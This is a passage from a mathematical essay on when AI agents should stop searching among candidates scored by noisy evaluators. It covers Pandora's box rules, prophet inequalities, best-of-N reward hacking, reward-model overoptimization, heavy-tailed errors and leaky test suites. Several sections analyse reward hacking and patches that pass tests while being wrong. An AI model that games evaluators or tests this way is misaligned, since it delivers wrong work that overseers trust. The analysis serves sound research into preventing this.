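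Even small errors in the searcher's beliefs could add up over a long search. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting loss for boxes with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for every value, the searcher's probability that a box contains no more than that value is off by at most $\epsilon$. With $n$ boxes, the expected loss compared with the best rule is then at most a constant times $n\epsilon$. If the constant were 1, an error of 0.01 would lose at most 0.05 with five boxes, but with a hundred boxes the bound would be 1, which is the whole range of values and so guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the searcher sees the exact value in every box it opens, so it covers errors in beliefs about unopened boxes but not errors in the scores of opened ones.

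### A second look or a new candidate

When scores are noisy, evaluating a candidate again can be worth more than drawing a new one, though it would be pointless if the scores were exact. *Optimal Policies for a Class of Search and Evaluation Problems* (MacQueen, 1964) analyses a searcher who gets some preliminary information about each option and can then take the option, move on to another, or pay for a test that gives more information before deciding.

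We can add this choice to the running example by letting the searcher score any candidate a second time, also for 0.05, with a fresh random error. Let $w$ be the expected payoff from abandoning the current candidate and starting afresh. A second score is useful only if it might change the decision, so it's worth buying when the posterior mean is close to $w$. From the first score to the second, the posterior mean changes by a random amount with variance $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. Working through the algebra gives $w = 0.84$ and this rule:

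- If the first score is below about 1.03, discard the candidate and draw another (77% of candidates).
- If it is above about 2.32, accept the candidate at once (5%).
- If it is in between, score the candidate again, and accept it if the two scores add up to at least 2.51 (18%).

Letting the searcher score a candidate a second time raises the expected payoff from 0.77 to 0.84, although the searcher does this for fewer than one candidate in five. Scoring every candidate twice would waste most of the extra evaluations on candidates that are plainly not good enough.

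All this holds only if the second error is independent of the first. Asking an AI judge again can help with its random error, but an agent that relies on a fixed set of tests would have to write different ones to get an independent error.

How many times should an agent rescore a fixed set of candidates? Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation*, study this for engineers comparing designs in a noisy simulator. When the engineer stops, the best choice is the design with the highest posterior mean. The question is whether another simulation might change that choice. If a further look at design $i$ would change its posterior mean by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the design's posterior mean differs from that of its best rival by $\Delta_i$, then the look is worth

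$$\sigma_i \left[ \phi(z) - z\,(1 - \Phi(z)) \right], \qquad z = \Delta_i/\sigma_i,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The knowledge-gradient stopping rule, which Frazier and Powell introduced in 2008, continues as long as this exceeds the cost of a look for at least one design.

A rule that looks only one step ahead is the best possible for identical boxes with exact scores, but it stops too early when scores are noisy. One noisy look may be very unlikely to change the decision even when fifty looks might well reverse it. Chick and Frazier tested the rule on the choice between one simulated design and a fallback of known value. When the noise was as large as the uncertainty about the design, the rule took about 7 looks on average, compared with 64 for the best rule, and earned 2.5% less. When the noise was ten times as large, it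 took about 11 looks instead of 322 and earned 57% less.

The proposed repair is simply to ask whether any number of further evaluations of one design would be worth the total resources they use. This reduced the losses to 0.15% and about 5%. An agent with a very noisy evaluator should do the same. If it considers only whether one more evaluation is worthwhile, it will often conclude that evaluation is useless when a larger batch would be well worth running.

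### Candidates not worth evaluating

Sometimes it is best to take a candidate without evaluating it. Weitzman's rule doesn't allow this, because Pandora must open a box before she can keep what's inside. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) removes this restriction. Its example is a student who has offers from several schools and can attend one without going to its visit day.

Say that school A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and that a visit costs 0.25. Its reservation value is 4, so a student who already has an alternative worth more than 4 shouldn't bother to visit. Doval adds a second threshold, the backup value $x^B$, at which a visit is worth exactly its cost as protection against a bad choice:

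$$E[\max(x^B - v, 0)] = c.$$

School A has a backup value of 2. If the student's alternative is worth less than 2, the student should enrol at A without visiting, because a visit would seldom change the decision, and when it did, the gain would be too small to cover the cost of the visit. A visit makes sense only if the alternative is worth between 2 and 4.

Noise in the evaluation brings these two thresholds closer together, because a noisy evaluation is less likely to change the decision. Suppose a candidate already exists, its true value is drawn from the normal distribution in the running example, and evaluating it costs 0.05. An exact evaluation is worthwhile if the agent's fallback is worth between −1.26 and 1.26. If the evaluation has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the range narrows to between −0.77 and 0.77, and with a standard deviation of 3 it narrows to between −0.20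 and 0.20. Above a standard deviation of about 7.9, the range disappears, and the agent should choose between the candidate and the fallback on its prior beliefs.

With several boxes, the option to skip evaluation complicates the order of search. Doval adds a school B, which is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability and also costs 0.25 to visit. Its reservation value is 2.5, lower than A's, so Weitzman's rule would send the student to A first. But visiting B first is better, because if B is worth 0, the student can enrol at A unseen and save the cost of a second visit. This order yields 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.56 for starting with A. When Doval adds a third school, whether the student should visit A or B next depends on what they find there, so no fixed ranking of the boxes is optimal.

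*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every case. It also shows that a policy with a payoff as close to the best as one likes can be found in polynomial time. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) independently proves the same approximation result.

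A much simpler approach guarantees half of the best payoff. The searcher calculates the expected payoffs of following Weitzman's rule and of taking the box with the highest average value without inspecting it, then chooses the better policy. This works because every search ends with either an inspected box or an uninspected one. Weitzman's rule yields at least as much as the best policy gets from searches that end with an inspected box, after all inspection costs, and the highest average value is at least what the best policy gets from the other searches. For an AI agent, the second policy means submitting the first answer from its strongest model without checking it.

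### When earlier candidates are lost

So far the searcher could always return to an earlier candidate. Some agents can't, for example when they are buying something at prices that expire. Results called prophet inequalities compare such a searcher's expected reward with that of a "prophet" who sees every value in advance and takes the best. If the $n$ values are independent draws from one known distribution, a single fixed threshold can secure at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the prophet's expected reward. If the values come from different distributions, the best possible guarantee is one half.

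The 63% comes from accepting the first value that reaches a threshold, set so that a random draw reaches it with probability $1/n$. The chance that at least one of the $n$ values reaches the threshold is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. A value that reaches it is worth, on average, at least as much as the prophet's reward.

Noise can eliminate this guarantee. Kim and Perchet (2026), in *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations*, construct a case in which each of $n$ candidates is worth 1 with probability $c/n$ and otherwise nothing, and the searcher sees each value with normal error. If $c = 1$, the prophet gets about 0.63 on average. But among 10,000 candidates with an error standard deviation of 1, many worthless ones score higher than a typical good one, and even the top-scoring candidate usually has well under a 1% chance of being good. As $n$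 grows, the searcher's share of the prophet's reward falls to zero, even if the searcher knows the distributions exactly. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (1998) avoided this problem by comparing the searcher with a weaker prophet, who sees all the scores in advance but not the true values.

Kim and Perchet keep the stronger prophet and give the searcher more information. Each candidate comes with a list of measurable features, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown. Their method for identically distributed candidates has three steps:

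1. Let a small share of the candidates go by, and use their features and noisy scores to estimate the weights. With 100,000 candidates, the experiments use about the first 2,150.
2. For each later candidate, estimate the value from its features and subtract a margin for uncertainty about the weights. The result is a lower confidence bound.
3. Accept the first candidate whose lower bound is so high that a random candidate's would reach it with probability $1/n$.

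As the number of candidates grows, this secures at least $1 - 1/e$ of the prophet's reward, provided that the prophet's reward does not shrink toward zero too quickly. This condition holds in most applications but fails in some searches where good candidates become rarer as the search gets longer.

Subtracting a margin from each estimate counts against candidates whose features are unlike those seen in the first step, where the estimate is least reliable. It doesn't make the searcher less likely to stop overall, because the threshold is also set on the lower bounds.

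When candidates come from different distributions, the threshold is half the expected value of the best remaining candidate, calculated with the estimated weights. This guarantees the searcher half the reward of a prophet who must also skip the learning phase. It can't guarantee half the full prophet's reward, because the only good candidates might appear during the learning phase. If the searcher can return to those candidates once, at the end of that phase, it is guaranteed half the full prophet's reward. Both guarantees again require that the prophet's reward doesn't vanish too fast.

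The method overcomes the noise by pooling information across candidates. When it decides, it ignores the current candidate's own score and uses only the candidate's features and the weights learned from earlier scores. An AI system could try the same thing with measurable properties of its answers, but the guarantee assumes that the errors average out to zero for every kind of candidate. If a judge consistently overrates long answers and length is one of the features, the regression will give length too much weight, and more data will make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

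## When does drawing more candidates make the chosen one worse?

If some bad candidates get the evaluator's highest scores, each extra draw makes best-of-N more likely to choose one. To work out when this starts to hurt, it helps to replace scores with percentiles. Let $u$ be the share of the base sampler's output that scores lower than a given candidate, and let $r(u)$ be the average true value of candidates at that percentile. The winner of $N$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $N$ candidates do, which has probability $u^N$. The winner's percentile therefore has density $N u^{N-1}$, and its expected true value is

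$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

With one draw, every percentile has the same weight, but with fifty, half the weight lies in the top 1.4% and the quality of the other candidates hardly matters.

Suppose that $r(u) = u$, so that a higher score means a better candidate, except that the top 5% of scores belong to worthless candidates. The formula gives

$$f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.95^{\,N+1}.$$

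The fraction $N/(N+1)$ is the expected true value that best-of-N would achieve without the flaw. It rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the other factor shrinks by 5% with every draw. With the flaw, the expected true value is 0.45 with one draw, peaks at 0.62 with four and falls to 0.07 with fifty. From fourteen draws onward, picking a candidate at random would be better.

If the flaw affects a share $\delta$ of candidates, the best number of draws is roughly $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so making the flaw ten times rarer only about triples that number. The best number is nine or ten when the flaw affects the top 1% of candidates, and 31 when it affects the top 0.1%. If it affects more than a quarter of candidates, even a second draw makes the chosen one worse.

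A rule that stops at the first score above a threshold has the same problem. It accepts a random candidate from above the threshold, so the best threshold is where candidates are as good as the average of those above it. In the 5% example, this means accepting anything in the top 31%, which takes 3.2 draws on average and yields 0.69, a little better than best-of-4. A higher threshold would lower the result even if draws took no time or computing power.

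An agent that knew about the flaw could do much better by discarding any candidate that scores in the top 5% and choosing the highest-scoring one left. That would yield 0.75 with four draws and 0.93 with fifty, and the result would never fall as draws were added, as the theorem on correct beliefs implies.

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues offer a general theorem about these curves. It requires that more search always shifts weight toward higher percentiles, which is true of best-of-N. The theorem states that the expected true value then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. This leaves four possible regimes:

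- **Steady improvement.** More draws always help.
- **Reward hacking.** The true value rises and then falls, as in the 5% example.
- **Reward grokking.** The true value falls and then rises. Turning the example upside down, so that higher scores mean worse candidates except for an excellent top 5%, gives 0.55 with one draw, 0.38 with four and 0.93 with fifty.
- **Immediate decline.** Any selection hurts, as it would if the whole top half of the scores were worthless.

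Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true value. Suppose candidates are worth 1 if they fall between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value rises from 0.61 with one draw to 0.74 with two, falls to 0.29 with 25, then climbs to 0.95 with 300, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with $N$.

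The theorem does hold if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. If $r$ rises and then falls, it crosses any level at most twice. Averaging with the weights $N u^{N-1}$ can't add crossings, so $f$ also crosses each level at most twice and can have only one peak. The 5% example meets this condition, but a developer can't be sure that a real evaluator does. In the example with two turns, a developer who raised $N$ until the true value first dropped would stop at two draws.

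Khalaf and colleagues also sort the regimes by the slope of $r$ at the bottom and top percentiles, but this shortcut can misclassify a curve. In the 5% example, $r$ is flat at the top because all those candidates are equally worthless, so the shortcut would classify the curve as steady improvement.

The hacking threshold is the amount of search at the peak. Differentiating $f$ with respect to $N$ and setting the result to zero gives

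$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + N \ln u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it. With four draws that percentile is the 78th, so one more draw shifts weight from candidates below it to those above. In the 5% example, the candidates between the 78th and 95th percentiles are good and the ones above are worthless. At the threshold, the value gained from the good ones equals the value lost from candidates below the 78th percentile. The equation gives $N = 3.9$, which rounds to four.

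Solving it requires $r(u)$, so Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, needs candidates whose true values are known. Without such candidates, an agent has to reason about how the errors are likely to be distributed.

### When a very high score is bad news

Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true value and an independent error, both averaging zero. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. If values and errors are both normal with the same spread, the first explanation is far more likely, because two moderately large deviations are much less rare than one enormous one. But a distribution can have heavy tails, which means the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values don't, the second explanation is more likely.

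Bayesian statisticians worked this out long before reward models existed. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to de Finetti in 1961. In 1973 Dawid established conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation has no influence on the final estimate, and in 1979 O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check. When an observation conflicts with the prior, the estimate follows whichever has the lighter-tailed distribution. Mudd and colleagues' method assumed a heavy-tailed distribution for the true effects, so it barely reduced a score of 10. Assuming one for the errors instead would have brought the estimate back toward zero.

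Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about candidates that score above a threshold $t$. They apply directly to a rule that accepts the first such candidate. They bear on best-of-N too, because once we know the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the candidates that would beat it. Both theorems assume that errors are independent of true values:

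- If large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of an accepted candidate grows without limit as $t$ rises.
- If the errors have a heavy tail, and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value returns to the base sampler's average as $t$ rises.

Kwa and colleagues call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is too strong in one respect, because when errors are independent of true value, the winner can't be worse on average than a random draw. A better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Heavy-tailed errors can remove all the benefit of searching, but the winner is worse on average than a random draw, as in the 5% example, only if the errors favour bad candidates.

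A milder case shows what this means for a stopping rule. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for 99 candidates in 100, but for the remaining one it has a standard deviation of 10. The expected true value at each score is then:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

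For scores up to about 4, the evaluator's rare lapses make almost no difference. Above 5, they produce most of the scores, and a candidate that scores 6 is worth less on average than one that scores 1. Best-of-N still picks the highest score. The candidate it picks is worth about 1.3 on average with fifty draws but only about 0.2 with a thousand.

The best rule therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the scores to accept. If each draw subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, as in the earlier examples, the agent should accept a score between about 1.5 and 5.6 and otherwise keep searching. An agent that has just drawn a score of 8 should continue, although every rule based on exact scores would stop there.

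The errors in this example technically have a light tail, because even the large ones are normally distributed. The expected true value eventually rises again as the score increases, but a candidate would need a score of about 190 to have the same expected true value as one with a score of 4.3. So a theorem about what happens as scores grow without limit may be a poor guide to the scores an agent will see.

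The example also assumes that errors add to the true value. If an error multiplies it instead, as when a judge exaggerates how good an answer is by some factor, Andrade and O'Hagan show that an extreme score is discounted only partly. For example, if true values are exponential with mean 1 and the density of the factor $x$ falls off as $1/x^3$, the expected true value approaches 3 as the score grows. Searching for still higher scores then achieves nothing but does no harm.

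It is uncertain how far such results apply to real evaluators. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, concludes that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would practically never have written it. This is mildly reassuring, but an error that occurs once in a million texts would probably not appear in a sample of 16,000. The first theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues expect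 that real errors are not.

Some work on language models uses "heavy tail" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many candidates score close to 1. It recommends more cautious selection in that case and bolder selection when high scores are rare. In the 5% example, high scores are no more common than any others. The danger comes entirely from what those scores mean, which the number of candidates near the top doesn't reveal.

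### Right answers against wrong ones

For problems with a definite answer, $r(u)$ is the share of candidates at percentile $u$ that are correct. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

A second draw helps exactly when the probability $q$ that the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one is more than one half. If a share $p$ of answers are correct, going from one draw to two changes the success rate by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$. The effect of a fiftieth draw depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers, which $q$ does not determine.

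If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread wins eventually, whatever the averages. Reward hacking occurs when correct answers have the higher mean ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and setting the two maxima equal gives

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

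The highest score among wrong answers catches up with the highest among correct ones after approximately $n^\star$ draws, and $n^\star$ is extremely sensitive to the spreads of the scores. If correct answers score 1 higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. An agent would need very good estimates of both spreads to set a useful limit on draws this way.

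Light tails alone do not make a long search safe. The normal distributions here have light tails, but Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that errors are independent of true value, and this reward model's errors are larger for wrong answers than for correct ones.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores:

1. After at least 32 draws, fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores.
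2. Assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers.
3. If the lower curve is wider, calculate $n^\star$, and stop once the search has reached it.

The rule was tested with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model whose accuracy declines especially often as draws increase. On the datasets where best-of-N declined, the rule gave higher accuracy with far fewer draws. On the others, it did not improve accuracy. The rule depends on the assumption in the second step. If a reward model gives its highest average score to a confident kind of wrong answer, the two curves look just as they would if those answers were right, and the rule reverses the labels.

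### Measured curves

Most measurements of these curves follow the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Getting people to judge thousands of answers takes too long, so a large "gold" reward model stands in for them. The gold model labels the data used to train smaller proxy models. Best-of-N then selects answers by their proxy score, and the gold model scores the chosen answers.

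Gao and colleagues plotted the result against the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the base sampler normally produces. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. This grows very slowly, from 2.9 with 50 draws to 8.0 with 8,192. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score's gain over a single draw follows

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The two coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer can predict the curve for a new one. Using a larger model to write the answers barely moved the peak. A better base sampler therefore gave better answers, but it did not make a longer search safe.

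The gain from searching also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain in gold score, at whichever $N$ achieved it, grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

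They explain this with a simple model in which true values are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt. For any way of using the comparisons, the gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the evaluator has learned nothing about the rest. Since $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$ for large $N$, the limit on the gain stops rising once the number of draws is a few times the number of relevant comparisons. It levels off but does not fall. A decline requires an evaluator that gives high scores to answers it has no basis for judging, instead of treating them as average.

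Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models on answers known to be right or wrong, so they did not need a gold model. They used six reward models that rank highly on a standard benchmark, including four from the Skywork-V2 series, to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to fall eventually. As $N$ grew, accuracy kept improving in some settings and levelled off or fell in others. The answers came from older models such as Llama-3-8B, so each pattern may be more or less common with current models.

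Drawing more candidates can make the chosen one worse even without a reward model. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up to 75 possible movements for a simulated robot arm at each decision and used a physics simulator to choose among them. They deliberately added errors to that simulator, such as making the arm respond too strongly to commands, and then carried out the chosen movement in an accurate simulator.

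Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the robot safely completed 43.8% of attempts with 1 draw and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, 75 draws raised the share to 49.8%. The errors therefore removed about half of the benefit of searching, but searching still helped on average.

On some tasks, however, results got worse with more draws. In one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 draws to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect clearly, and a difference of that size could be chance with 50 attempts at each setting.

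Their count of individual decisions is more convincing because it compares different values of $N$ on the same saved situations and candidates. They added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and a rule discarded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted would be unsafe. The system still chose 95 unsafe movements when it had 5 candidates per decision, and 161 when it had 75. A safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions can't remove these movements, because they have already passed it.

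## How many tries are worth making against a check that sometimes passes wrong answers?

An agent that uses a pass/fail check can submit the first candidate that passes. Whether that candidate is right depends on three rates. Let $p$ be the chance that a try is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Let $a$ be the chance that a try is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that the verifier accepts it at all:

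$$a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

The agent succeeds on try $k$ if the verifier rejects the first $k-1$ candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding these up over $N$ tries gives

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that anything passes within $N$ tries, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The chance of success never falls as $N$ grows, but it can't rise above $a/s$, the precision ceiling. If a model fixes a bug one time in 50, and the tests pass every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 29%. Ten tries succeed 15% of the time. A hundred tries practically reach the ceiling, so more tries add almost nothing.

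*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for an agent that draws all $N$ candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. This is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes, so drawing more after a pass does not raise the chance of success. The paper also shows that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most $N$ times their average rate. With a rate of 0.1% and ten tries, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the ceiling matters mainly in long searches or with checks that pass wrong answers more often.

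The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted candidates, the odds of a correct one are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{f}.$$

The verifier multiplies the model's own odds of being right by $\tau/f$, and extra tries change neither the odds nor the ratio. False rejections lower the ceiling as well as delaying the search, because they reduce $\tau$. With GPT-5.6-sol's tests from Lu and colleagues' collection, the ceiling for an agent that is right one time in five was about 52%. It would be 69% if the tests accepted every correct patch instead of half of them. Each time the tests reject a correct patch, the agent tries again, and the next patch they accept may be wrong.

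A strict check can still be the better one if the agent has many tries. On the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted only 34% of correct patches but at most about 3% of wrong ones, so passing them multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by roughly 11. On SWE-bench Multilingual, its tests accepted 79% of correct patches and 17% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by only 4.5. With a single try, strictness is harmful because a wrong rejection leaves the agent with nothing to submit. Iyengar studied an agent that made one attempt at each of 492 software issues, with a language model judging the patches. Submitting only the patches that the judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

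### What a rejection reveals

If an agent knows how hard its task is, an answer that passes the check on the thousandth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. If computing is also free, the agent should either keep trying until an answer passes or never start. A finite limit on tries is best only if accepting a wrong answer does harm and the agent doesn't know how hard the task is.

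In practice, some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark on an average of 27% of tries. Iyengar calculates from the model's stored answers that ten tries solve 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96%.

An example shows how this produces a stopping point. Half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.5 chance of success per try, and half are hard, with a 0.02 chance. The tests pass all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A correct submission earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and giving up earns nothing.

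| Try | Chance that the task is easy, before this try | Chance that a pass on this try is correct | Correct submissions so far | Wrong submissions so far | Average payoff so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.88 | 26.0% | 3.7% | 0.223 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.82 | 38.8% | 6.6% | 0.322 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.73 | 45.3% | 9.0% | 0.363 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.62 | 48.8% | 11.1% | 0.377 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.52 | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.378 |
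| 6 | 3% | 0.43 | 52.1% | 14.7% | 0.374 |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most answers that pass are wrong. An answer that passes on the sixth try is more likely to be wrong than right, so the agent should give up after five rejections even if computing is free. An agent that continued until something passed would submit a correct answer 62% of the time and a wrong one 38%. Its average payoff would be 0.24, barely more than from a single try.

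If accepting a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, another try is worthwhile only while the precision of a pass exceeds $c/(1+c)$. Precision falls with every rejection, so the agent can stop the first time this condition fails. In the example, it should make three tries if $c$ is 2, two if $c$ is 4, and none if $c$ is 8. If $c$ is below about 0.4, it should keep trying until an answer passes, because even a pass on a hard task is worth accepting.

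### A rule for a range of difficulties

Real tasks don't fall into two neat groups. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes solve rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and when $\alpha$ is small, many tasks have a solve rate near 0. If the first $n$ tries at a task all fail, its solve rate then follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta+n$.

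This leads to a simple stopping rule. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, it rejects a try with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. When $f$ is the same for every task, the factor $1-f$ reveals nothing about difficulty, so a rejection shifts the agent's beliefs exactly as a known failure would. The odds that the next try is correct are then $\alpha/(\beta+n)$. A wrong try passes with probability $f$ and loses $c$, so another try pays as long as $\alpha/(\beta+n) > cf$, or

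$$n < \frac{\alpha}{cf} - \beta.$$

Meir and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, based on how slowly the share of unsolved problems shrinks with more tries. The model solves about 64% of the problems on the first try, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.2. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as accepting a right one is good, the model should make seven tries when 5% of wrong answers pass, and 34 when 1% do. For an older coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, they estimate $\alpha$ at only 0.12, and the first-try success rate is 14%. Under the same assumption, the agent should make two tries when 5% of wrong answers pass, and 12 when 1% do.

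These limits are rough because they come from a curve fitted to two numbers per model. But they show that the worthwhile number of tries is nearly proportional to $1/f$, so better tests raise that number much more than cheaper computing does.

### Measured limits in programming

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of simple Python problems. They used the original tests as the verifier, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests, as a proxy for true correctness. For each model they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

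One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers. Programs that passed were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them. For several models, the precision ceiling was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single try, so they could not match that rate with any number of tries.

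Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors, using only HumanEval. A correct submission earned 1, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding nothing that passed earned 0. They replayed each search 1,000 times, with up to 200 tries in a different order each time. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With high enough penalties, the best number was zero.

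They explain this with the same mechanism as in the example above. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, and false acceptances are more common on the tasks that remain. In their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the check. The best number of tries is then two if an error does as much harm as a success does good, and one if it does twice as much harm.

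The limit wasn't always so low. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong acceptances rose slowly with the number of tries, which made much longer searches worthwhile when penalties were small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

False acceptances also occur on real software issues, as Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests showed. *UTBoost* (2025) likewise added tests to SWE-bench and found 170 wrongly accepted patches in the Lite version and 92 in the Verified version. Yu and colleagues examined 100 wrongly accepted patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. An agent can easily produce such patches without seeing the tests.

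### When some tests are leakier than others

The share of wrong answers that pass the tests varies widely between tasks, but the stopping rule above assumes it is the same for all of them. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from a contest benchmark and found that on most tasks no wrong program passed the public tests, while on a few tasks many did.

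Differences in how strict the tests are have the opposite effect from differences in difficulty, because they make later passes more trustworthy. In a simple example, each try has a 0.02 chance of success on every task. Half the tasks have tests that never pass a wrong answer, and half have tests that pass 10% of them. A pass on the first try is correct only 29% of the time. After 20 rejections on the same task, a pass is correct 65% of the time, because the rejections are evidence that the test is strict. A less strict test would probably have passed something by then.

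So a late pass is less trustworthy than an early one if tasks differ mainly in difficulty, but more trustworthy if they differ mainly in test quality. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the effect of difficulty was stronger. The balance between the two effects might explain why the share of wrong acceptances rose faster for some models than for others, but they did not test this.

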